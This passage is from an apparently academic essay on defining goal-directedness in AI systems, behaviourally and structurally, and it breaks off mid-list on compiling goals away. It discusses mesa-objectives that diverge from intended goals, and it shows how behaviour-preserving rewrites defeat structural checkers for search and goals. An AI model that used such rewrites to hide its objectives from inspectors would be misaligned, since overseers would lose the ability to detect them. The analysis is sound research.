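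A commenter under Yudkowsky's post noted that a high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against one, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 times. The evidence depends on how well each hypothesis predicts the actual outcome.

### Agents and devices

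Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make that comparison directly. They describe a system in two ways. A "device" description says which output follows which input. An "agent" description gives a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes, and assumes that the system usually picks one of the best actions for that function. They then average over many possible devices and many possible agents, giving each a prior weight. Write M_d for the probability that the device descriptions together assign to the observed outputs y, given the inputs x, and M_g for the probability that the agent descriptions assign to them. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

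$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent heads for one balloon, with some chance of a mistake at each step. The possible devices choose a move using only the previous move and the kind of cell in front. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

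| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

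The path of the triangle that goes straight to a balloon is over 900 times more likely under the agent descriptions. A simple rule predicts the wall-follower's path better than the agent descriptions do, even though the wall-follower might seem to want to avoid walls. These results cover hand-picked paths and only four possible goals, so they show that the method gives sensible answers in clear cases, not that it would work on a complicated system.

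### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how much a goal helps to predict a policy compared with random guessing. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it for a policy π and a utility function U:

1. For each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This is what we would expect from a system if we knew only how well it does on U.
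2. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts what π actually does.
3. Subtract the score that uniform guessing would get.

If Π_U is the set of policies from the first step and A is the set of available actions, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action π takes, and the expectation is over what happens when π chooses the actions.

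MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The most random policy with the same success rate also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average natural logarithm of the probability this policy assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always moves away from it. Both get the same score because MEG reflects how unlikely the performance is to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give a negative score to a policy that always avoids the cheese.

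We can apply MEG to the grid navigator in the four-move example, with a utility of 1 for ending on the target and 0 otherwise. The most random policy that always arrives takes each of the two shortest paths half the time, so it assigns probability 1/2 to the navigator's route. Random guessing assigns it 1/256. MEG is therefore log 128, which is 4.85 in natural logarithms or 7 bits, the same as the optimisation power with random moves as the baseline. The maximum for four moves is 8 bits, and the navigator scores one bit less because the goal of reaching the target does not explain why it breaks the tie in favour of north.

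### Every policy is optimal for some objective

A designer who may choose any utility function can make any policy look goal-directed. One way is to assign a utility of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a compact version for policies that choose actions at random. Suppose that an agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their long-term value, and let its reward be

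$$r(a, s) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Since the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, the value of every future state is log 1 = 0. The agent therefore chooses action a with probability exp(r(a, s)) = π(a | s), which is the policy we started with.

Allowing constant utility functions has a similar effect. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that anything would then count as an agent, because every action is equally good under a constant function. Treating a system as such an agent never leads to a false prediction, or to an informative one.

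In a debate about whether advanced AI will tend to have goals, Rohin Shah argued that expected utility theory cannot show that a system will behave in a goal-directed way, because any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that a hypothesis can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, because it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. This reply works only if some utility functions are more likely than others to begin with. All the measures above need an assumption of this kind.

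One option is to penalise complicated utility functions. A function that lists the right action for every situation is about as long as the policy itself, so we might as well describe the system as a device. But the result depends on how we set the penalty. Orseau and colleagues consider giving every possible device program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. Some of these programs contain a general-purpose planner, so any agent description has an equivalent device description that is longer by at most a fixed amount, which limits how strong the evidence for agency can get. If we also penalise devices for their running time, but don't penalise agents for planning time, nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on utility functions, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the idea of agency.

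The other option, which MacDermott and colleagues take, is to limit what utility functions can depend on. If they can depend on a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would tell us little. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend using other variables, such as the states of the environment. But the choice of variables also affects the score. If utility depends only on where the robot ends up, the navigator in our example gets 7 bits. If it can also depend on the route, we can assign value to passing through the north-west corner, which raises the score to 8 bits. If a system pursues something we didn't think to include, its score may be misleadingly low.

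Even with these choices made, we may not be able to tell from a system's behaviour which goal it has. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's result that even if we know exactly how an agent turns rewards into choices, its policy determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the state. For example, we could add a bonus for every step towards the target and an equal penalty for every step away, and the navigator's policy would still be optimal. This makes the goal harder to identify, but it doesn't prevent us from calling the system goal-directed.

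### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan gave two counterexamples to the idea that a system optimises an objective if the objective reaches much higher values than it would without the system. The first came from Abram Demski, another researcher on agents. A cap screwed onto a bottle keeps the water in far better than no cap or a loose one. But the cap is a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in, and it isn't trying to do anything.

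Yudkowsky's message-length test excludes the bottle cap because its shape is simpler to describe than an optimiser would be. Filan was uneasy about this answer, since some systems that are easy to predict from their source code should still count as optimisers. To avoid relying on it, Filan gave a second example, the liver, which is complex and hard to describe. If Filan's liver stopped working, Filan would die and stop earning money, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make Filan much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say the liver is optimising Filan's bank balance.

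One commenter suggested that bottle caps and livers are both products of real optimisers, namely people and evolution. Filan replied that a definition based on being "downstream" of an optimiser would still connect livers to bank balances, and might make natural selection or the earth's crust part of a system for maximising the number of Holiday Inns.

Another commenter proposed looking at more environments. An ordinary bottle cap keeps the water in only under a narrow range of conditions, while a superintelligent cap with its own manufacturing equipment would keep it in even if people tried hard to get it out. The liver seems to fail this test too. If someone offered Filan a large sum for having a failing liver, his liver would carry on detoxifying. The counterexamples are therefore strong objections to definitions that consider one environment, but much weaker objections to Shimi's, which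 counts what a system would do in all environments. MEG is closer to the single-environment definitions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system actually encounters, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

### Finite tests and undecidability

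Nobody can observe what a system would do in every environment, and on untested inputs it may pursue a different goal or none at all. Shimi acknowledged that knowing a system's full behaviour could take infinite resources, and so wanted to infer the unobserved behaviour from internal structure. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the related problem of what an AI system might do after its environment changes, given that its past behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world.

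Tests can also fail to detect purpose in a system that lacks the ability to act on it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives the example of a brain that intends actions its body cannot carry out. The body's constraints don't reduce the brain's capacity for agency, but an observer would see little sign of it.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which tested a real system on a task very similar to the grid navigator's. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to move to a goal on grids from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15. It chose an optimal move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but this could be because those grids were harder rather than because the model was less goal-directed. Rotating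 or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. In another test, the model had to collect a key to open a door, and it reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. These results fit a model with a weak second goal of collecting keys, but they also fit one that just tends to treat keys as useful.

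Rice's theorem also limits behavioural definitions. If a definition includes some policies and excludes others, no procedure can decide for every program whether it meets the definition. This applies to numerical measures too, because "has a MEG above 1 bit on this task" is a property of the policy. An undecidable definition can still be clear. Programmers know what "sorts every list correctly" means, although no procedure can check it for every program. And if a navigator handles only 3-by-3 grids and must answer within a fixed time, an inspector could calculate its MEG exactly by trying every input.

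### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with cases where MEG seems to fail. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse can do no better at getting cheese than by wandering at random. The same is true if a stone replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In each case, purposeful and random behaviour are indistinguishable.

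MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is zero if a system cannot affect the utility in question, and they interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence against one. On that reading, zero is the right score for a mouse with no cheese to find. Tom Everitt and colleagues have suggested first measuring a system's capabilities, then comparing its behaviour with the best that those capabilities allow. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that this could help with such cases, which they describe as technical problems that researchers could easily fix.

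Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual objection is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want the cheese only if it can eat it today. We can add another condition to any goal we describe, and they see no general way to tell which version a system is pursuing. MEG also assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and one mouse may move away from the cheese as a bluff. Calculating the best strategies for several agents quickly becomes infeasible as the number of possible decisions grows.

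Rajcic and Søgaard infer that measuring goal-directedness shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. The measurement still isn't arbitrary, because once we choose the variables and the possible utility functions, the navigator's score is 7 bits for every observer. Dennett made a similar point about beliefs, that two interpretations of a person may work about equally well, but whether they do is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument therefore shows that goal-directedness is relative to a choice of description, which is a problem mainly for those who want one correct answer about what a system's goal is. They don't object to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers are clear about the assumptions, but they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents.

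Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system avoids the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers take this as evidence that systems can realise the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it. But Arghal and colleagues examined the values GPT-OSS-20B calculates as it runs, rather than its weights, and could partly recover the positions of the robot and the goal, along with the moves the model was planning.

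Recent work still relies on behavioural measures while looking for something better. *Math for AI safety* (2026) finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for predicting AI agents, but says mathematicians still need to define "goal" and "belief" precisely. In the meantime, it suggests measuring a system's time horizon, the difficulty of the hardest tasks it completes about half the time, which requires no account of what a goal is. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on systems to test whether they contain mechanisms that store goals or only appear to have goals. MacDermott and colleagues also hope to extend MEG to utility functions that depend on a neural network's hidden states. Such a measure would no longer be purely behavioural, because it could score the three grid navigators differently based on their different internal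 states.

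## Defining goal-directedness by internal structure

A structural definition has to specify which parts or processes make a program goal-directed. Filan wanted a definition that engineers could check from source code, and later wrote that nobody seemed to have found one. Dovetail's page *Defining agents* lists the same research problem, which is to find a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent and, if so, where. Several researchers have informally described what such a criterion should test for.

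### What the definitions require

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to have both an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. Planning algorithms meet both conditions, and so do learning algorithms, which search through possible settings of a model's parameters. Neural networks that label images generally do not, because they don't optimise anything themselves, even though training has optimised them to make few errors. TreeQN is a neural network that does qualify. It is designed to look ahead through a tree of predicted states before estimating how good an action is.

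The second condition lets Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of objective. A system's "behavioural objective" is the one a perfect observer would infer from what it does. Arguably even a brick has one, which is to behave like a brick. The "mesa-objective" is the one a trained optimiser actually uses to choose between candidates. Suppose a robot learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. It might be choosing routes that reach a door or routes that reach something red, and its behaviour in those mazes doesn't show which. If a later maze has blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the two objectives lead to different places. An engineer who could find the objective inside the robot could predict where it would go.

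In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth defines a search process as a module that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan or solution. Wentworth calls it a common misconception that searching means listing possible actions and evaluating their consequences, which is only "brute-force search". The goal and the plan must account for the module's whole interaction with the rest of the system, so that they form what statisticians call a Markov blanket. Anyone who knows the goal and the plan learns nothing more about the rest of the system by looking inside the module. Random disturbances, such as a cosmic ray occasionally altering a brain's picture of the world, don't violate this condition because they carry no information from outside.

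Wentworth wants the world model to be a module too, but is less sure how it should connect to the rest. It probably takes in observations, answers queries from the search process, and contains the things that goals refer to. Wentworth calls the form of these queries "a wide-open question".

This definition is only partly structural. Whether a system has a module with the right connections depends on its internal structure, but whether that module is a search process depends on the function it computes. A module that stores a plan for every goal it might receive would also count as a search process, because it would return the same plans as one that works them out. Rice's theorem therefore applies to the requirement that the module be a search process.

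The working hypothesis of Dovetail's researchers is that an agent has three parts. The first is a world model, which starts with no information about which world the agent is in and updates as observations arrive. The second is a planner, which proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes. The third is a representation of the agent's values, which determines the preferred outcome and so the action. The researchers expect many capable systems to resemble this pattern only loosely, so they treat agent structure as a matter of degree.

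Mark Xu proposes a less demanding definition in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*. On this definition, an agent's mechanism is goal-directed if its insides divide, at least roughly, into a part that holds a goal and an optimisation process that pursues it. The part that holds the goal should be fairly compact, and the process should work in a broad range of environments. Xu also applies Dennett's test to mechanism rather than behaviour, so describing the system in terms of a goal should help us predict what we will find inside it.

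Xu conjectured that, under suitable assumptions, agents whose behaviour is goal-directed will also have goal-directed mechanisms. But Xu added that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a maze solver might use either a set of good heuristics or a depth-first search. Shimi replied that those two solvers would behave the same only in the mazes used to train and test them. Shimi is probably right about most heuristics, but the plan lister and the distance spreader agree on every grid.

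### Four criteria and three navigators

These definitions overlap, but they don't coincide. Hubinger and colleagues do not ask for a world model or for a goal that could be exchanged for another. Wentworth asks for both but accepts any method of finding plans. Xu wants the goal to be separable from the process that pursues it, and leaves the world model out. Four criteria cover most of what they ask for:

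| Criterion | What a checker looks for | Plan lister | Distance spreader | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit search | Candidate plans or actions that the program generates and selects among by a represented objective | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Represented objective | A stored standard of success that determines the choice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separable world model | A part that predicts the results of actions, whatever the goal | Yes | Partly | No |
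| Replaceable goal | A part that an engineer can overwrite so that the rest pursues a new goal | Yes | Yes | Only among the targets it has rows for |

The plan lister meets all four. Its world model is the routine that traces any plan on the grid and returns where the robot would end up, without using the target. An engineer could replace the goal by changing the test "ends on the target" to "ends in the top row", and the rest of the program would find a shortest route there.

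The lookup table generates no candidates and cannot be used to predict what would happen if the robot moved north. It also has no represented objective, because a checker would have to find something that marks reaching the target as success, and the table contains no such marker. The target is part of the key to every row, but that is not enough, since a program that ran away from the target would also need the target in its keys.

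The table does better on the replaceable goal. If an engineer changes the target in its input, the table sends the robot to the new cell as efficiently as the other two programs would. It fails only when its rows don't cover the new kind of goal. For example, someone would have to work out a new set of answers to send the robot to the top row. Whether the table passes therefore depends on how broad a "fairly broad range" of goals has to be.

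The distance spreader clearly has a represented objective, its stored distances. Its goal is also easy to replace; for example, if it starts by giving 0 to every open cell in the top row, it will head for the top row. It is less clear whether the program has a world model. It has a rule for which open cells are neighbours, and that rule doesn't depend on the target. But it never predicts where a plan would lead, and the map of distances it steers by is useful for only one target.

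It is harder to settle whether the program searches. Programmers would call its method a breadth-first search, because it visits all the cells at one distance before any further away. But these cells are not candidate outputs. The program numbers every cell it can reach, rejects none of them, and would assign the same numbers wherever the robot stood.

One could instead look for the search in the last step, where the program compares up to four neighbouring cells and picks one with the lowest number. The candidates are possible outputs and the score is explicit, so this step seems to satisfy the wording of Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But a typical image classifier also scores every label and outputs the one with the highest score, and they don't want to count image classifiers. A definition that excludes the classifier because it only compares finished scores would have trouble including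 the distance spreader based on its last step.

Wentworth's definition avoids this difficulty. The spreading routine takes any target and returns a map of the best move from every cell, so it counts as a search process, like the plan lister. The disagreement is about whether a search process has to try out candidates or only has to solve for any goal it is given. Gradient ascent, Filan's example of an optimisation algorithm, is also a poor fit for the idea of trying out candidates, because it keeps a single candidate and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that improves the score.

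In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues write that they are ultimately worried about optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and they think this is reasonable, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

The navigators give some support to both doubts. The distance spreader pursues the target as consistently as the plan lister does, so if the distance spreader doesn't count as searching, search isn't necessary for goal-directedness. Search isn't sufficient either. Suppose a program draws a new target at random before every move and then lists plans for reaching it. It searches at every step with an explicit objective, but it wanders the grid and pursues no target for longer than one move.

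### What it means to contain a search

The verdicts in the table were easy to reach because a programmer had already divided each navigator into routines with recognisable jobs. A trained neural network has no such divisions. It consists of a short program for multiplying and adding, which is the same whatever the network has learned, and a very long list of numbers. A checker that looked for a fixed code pattern would miss any search the network had learned, just as it would miss a plan lister whose loop someone had rewritten. The checker needs a more abstract test that matches the states a system goes through with the steps of a search algorithm.

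Xu illustrates the problem with finite automata. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, updates its state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state.

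A nondeterministic automaton with 11 states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is 1. Whenever it reads a 1, it may treat that symbol as the tenth from the end, and it then accepts if exactly nine more symbols follow. A deterministic automaton has only one possible move for each symbol, so its state must record the last ten symbols, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Any nondeterministic automaton with n states has a deterministic equivalent whose states are sets of the original states, and there are 2ⁿ such sets.

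Since the two machines accept the same strings, nondeterminism cannot be a property of the input-output function. Xu therefore distinguishes two senses. A machine is behaviourally nondeterministic to the extent that a nondeterministic automaton is the simpler description of what it does. It is mechanistically nondeterministic if its mechanism has nondeterministic transitions. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one is nondeterministic only in the behavioural sense. Xu wants to treat goal-directedness the same way.

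Shimi objected that nobody can build a nondeterministic mechanism, because real machines are either deterministic or random. To run the 11-state automaton on an ordinary computer, a programmer can store 11 bits that record which states it could be in, and update them all after each symbol. Individually, the bits follow the transitions of the nondeterministic automaton, but together they pass through the 1,024 states of the deterministic one. Both descriptions fit the same run, and which one we get depends on how we divide the program's memory.

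The plan lister and the distance spreader are related in a similar way. The plan lister follows one path at a time, while the distance spreader tracks a set of cells equally far from the target, so it is not surprising that people disagree about which of them searches.

### Rocks, walls and automata

A very permissive test for whether a system runs an algorithm would accept any mapping from the system's sequence of states to the algorithm's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) calls this the simple mapping account of computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on this account, every ordinary object runs every finite automaton.

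Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between states A and B. The rock is always exposed to radiation from its surroundings, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Its states in the seven successive minutes can be labelled s₁ to s₇. If "A" is defined as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "B" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, then the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. We could also pair 90 successive states of a rock with the 90 plans that the plan lister tries on the grid with one wall. John Searle similarly argued that a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar.

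Putnam gave a second version of the argument, for automata with inputs and outputs. The mapping must respect the system's real inputs and outputs, which excludes rocks. But Putnam argued that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If so, functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on running the right program, reduces to behaviourism. Structural definitions of agency would likewise reduce to behavioural ones, because every program that makes the navigator's moves would count as listing plans.

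Chalmers replied that a mapping must also hold for states the system never enters during the run. If the system were in a state that maps to A, it would have to go into one that maps to B, however it had reached the first state. The rock fails this test because its sequence of states depends on its surroundings, and slightly different conditions that morning would have produced a different sequence.

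However, Chalmers found that this restriction is not enough. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number it receives, and another works through a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then also outputs 0. We can give the first machine two extra parts that don't affect its output: a record of all its inputs, and a dial with spare settings. Every history of inputs now leaves it in a different state, so we can label each state with the state the prime tester would be in after the same history. We can use the dial's spare settings for any remaining states of the prime tester. This mapping satisfies all the conditions, so the machine that only outputs 0 also counts as testing for primes.

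The same construction works for the navigators. Suppose both programs handle only 3-by-3 grids and answer after the same fixed delay. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the distance spreader, it implements the plan lister.

Chalmers's solution is to require more internal detail. The state of a "combinatorial state automaton" has several components, and each must correspond to a separate physical region. The automaton's transition rules must hold for every combination of the components' values. A record of past inputs can't satisfy this, because changing one component has to affect the others in the way the algorithm requires.

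Chalmers admits that this restriction still allows a few systems that it should exclude. For example, a system in which every component keeps a full record of all the components' earlier values would satisfy the definition, but nobody could build it. With three components, it would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. The restriction also excludes some systems that it should allow. Computers with virtual memory move a variable's value from one physical location to another, so the variable has no region of its own. But if we allow components to overlap freely, the extra requirement has no effect, and the machine with the input record qualifies again.

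The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other restrictions, each with difficulties of its own:

| A mapping is acceptable only if | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The states it uses represent something | We may need to know what a system computes before we can tell which of its representations matter |
| The states have a syntax like that of a language | It is hard to define syntax without relying on meaning, and computers can also process strings that have no such syntax |
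| The parts belong to a mechanism in which each has a function | We need an independent account of what each part is for |
| The physical states grouped under one label are physically similar | We need a standard of similarity |

Two of the criteria for agency, a represented objective and a world model, already require that a program's states represent something. A checker cannot look for either without some view of what makes part of a program represent anything.

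### Matching algorithms to neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms trained networks have learned, face this problem in practice. Many use a framework called causal abstraction, which tests a mapping by intervening on the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the framework to Putnam's and Searle's arguments, and notes that philosophers had presumed that causal and other stricter constraints would defeat those arguments.

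In a standard test case, a network receives four inputs and has to determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. One possible algorithm computes each equality separately and then compares the results. To test whether the network does this, researchers choose a part of its internal state that might hold the answer to "are the first two equal?". They run the network on one set of inputs where the answer is yes and another where it is no, then copy that part of the state from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should flip. The proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect is the "interchange intervention accuracy".

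A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first transform its internal state with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They make the swap in the new coordinates and then transform back. If h(x) is the network's internal state on input x, and S is the set of coordinates assigned to the variable, the state after the swap is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big([\phi(h(x'))]_S,\ [\phi(h(x))]_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

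Researchers usually require φ to be linear, such as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this requirement. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered, as sentences can.
2. No layer of the network loses information about the input.
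3. For every layer and every output, some internal state of that layer produces the output.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The result assumes that each layer retains all the information in the input and can be set to produce any output. These assumptions suggest that the result holds because a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself, instead of the network. The map can recover the input from the network's state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose a state that produces that output.

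<br>

This closely resembles Putnam's second argument. Once a network behaves correctly, it implements every algorithm that produces the same behaviour. A network that solved the grid task and met the other assumptions would match the plan lister and the distance spreader equally well. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions doesn't prevent this, because the alignment map mixes the neurons before anyone divides them into parts.

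The experiments went further than the theorem, because they found matches even in networks that couldn't solve the task. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to a network with random weights with over 80 percent accuracy. They also tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on predicting the recipient's name in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. Only the larger models learned to do this, yet non-linear maps matched a simple algorithm perfectly to models of every size before any training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map had matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

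Some matches were hard to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for an equality-task algorithm that begins by copying the first input, but none did better than about 50 percent. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training on limited data may not find it.

### Restricting the alignment map

Requiring the map to be linear removes much of the problem. On the sentence task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only with the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But researchers have found some concepts that networks seem to store non-linearly, and a checker limited to linear maps could miss a search whose variables are stored that way.

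*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also link causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher was looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexible linear maps, but the more flexible maps were more likely to find spurious variables.

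Another option is to allow non-linear maps but penalise complicated ones. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Interpretability researchers debated the same trade-off for probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's internal state, and never settled it.

A checker could instead require the map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on different ones, it failed. This requirement would rule out some maps that had only memorised their training data, but not all spurious maps, since the ones that matched untrained models did work on test sentences they had not seen.

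One can also go back to requiring something like Chalmers's separate regions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under every corresponding intervention, yet this doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A "constructive" abstraction does show this, because it divides the network's variables into blocks and assigns at most one of the algorithm's variables to each block. But applied directly to neurons, it would miss many real variables, because a single neuron often helps represent several concepts.

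### Several algorithms in one network

Even with simple maps, a network can match more than one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could enumerate the possible explanations.

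They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They found 85, which had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to swaps exactly as the algorithms' gates would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

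As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the ambiguity, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

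Méloux and colleagues tested toy networks, and did not test search algorithms. They accept that larger networks might be less ambiguous, but think someone would have to show why. If search algorithms are similarly ambiguous, a checker has to choose between two unsatisfactory rules. It could flag a network when at least one acceptable mapping makes it a searcher, but this risks flagging networks that merely admit such a description. If it instead required every acceptable mapping to make the network a searcher, a single alternative description would be enough to clear it.

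Méloux and colleagues suggest two ways forward. Researchers could tighten the criteria, so that an explanation has to account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Or they could accept that several explanations may be equally valid, and judge them by whether they help people predict and control the network.

The second approach suits some of the four criteria better than others. To test for a replaceable goal, an engineer can overwrite the part that seems to hold the goal and see whether the system competently pursues the new one in unfamiliar environments. If it does, the engineer has found a way to redirect the system, even if other descriptions of the network fit equally well. The edit has to be simple, because a complicated one could itself be doing the planning. Explicit search has no comparable test, because two descriptions of a network might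 predict its behaviour equally well and support the same interventions while only one describes a search.

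## Programs with the same behaviour that defeat each structural criterion

The proofs of Rice's theorem defeat a criterion with programs that run it on their own text, which few real programs would do. But a programmer can also change whether a program meets each of the four criteria by rewriting it in ordinary ways, often with techniques that engineers already use to make programs faster. Each rewrite below keeps the grid navigator's moves the same, at least for some range of inputs.

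### Storing the answers in a table

A programmer can turn the plan lister into the lookup table by running it on all 11,520 inputs for 3-by-3 grids, recording each answer, and then deleting the plan lister. The two programs agree on every 3-by-3 grid because the table's answers came from the plan lister. This method, called tabulation, works for any program that always halts and has a finite number of possible inputs.

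Replacing the program with a lookup table removes the search, the represented objective and the world model, so it no longer meets the three criteria that require them, even though it navigates as well as before. The table takes a lot of memory, with 4,456,448 rows needed even for 4-by-4 grids.

A programmer can also replace search with a table one row at a time. Suppose a navigator looks up its input in a table and lists plans only if it finds no row. With an empty table it always lists plans, and with all 11,520 rows it never does. Its moves are the same however many rows the table has, yet a yes-or-no criterion that separates these two cases has to switch from yes to no at some row. If the criterion is whether the program ever searches, a navigator with 11,519 rows still counts as an agent, although it searches on only one input. Chess programs also mix the two methods when they play the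 opening from a stored book and search once the book runs out. Dovetail treats agent structure as a matter of degree, which suits these cases better, although someone would still have to decide how to measure the degree.

The table only partly defeats the replaceable-goal criterion, because it still has rows for other targets. The programmer can defeat the criterion fully by keeping only the rows for one target. On 3-by-3 grids, 1,280 of the rows have the target in the north-east corner. If the robot only ever has to go there, the program doesn't need a target as input, and an engineer who inspects it finds no target to change.

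### Compiling the goal away

Robotics researchers in the 1980s removed goals from running programs on purpose, because planning takes time that a moving robot may not have. Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, presented a programming language for this called Gapps. It works as follows:

1. The programmer states a top-level goal, which can be to perform an action, to make a condition true, or to keep a condition true.
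2. The programmer writes rules that reduce goals to simpler ones. For example, to get to a place, turn towards it if you aren't facing it, and otherwise move towards it.
3. A compiler, which translates the programmer's text into something the machine can run, applies these rules until only actions are left. This gives a list of conditions, each paired with an action.
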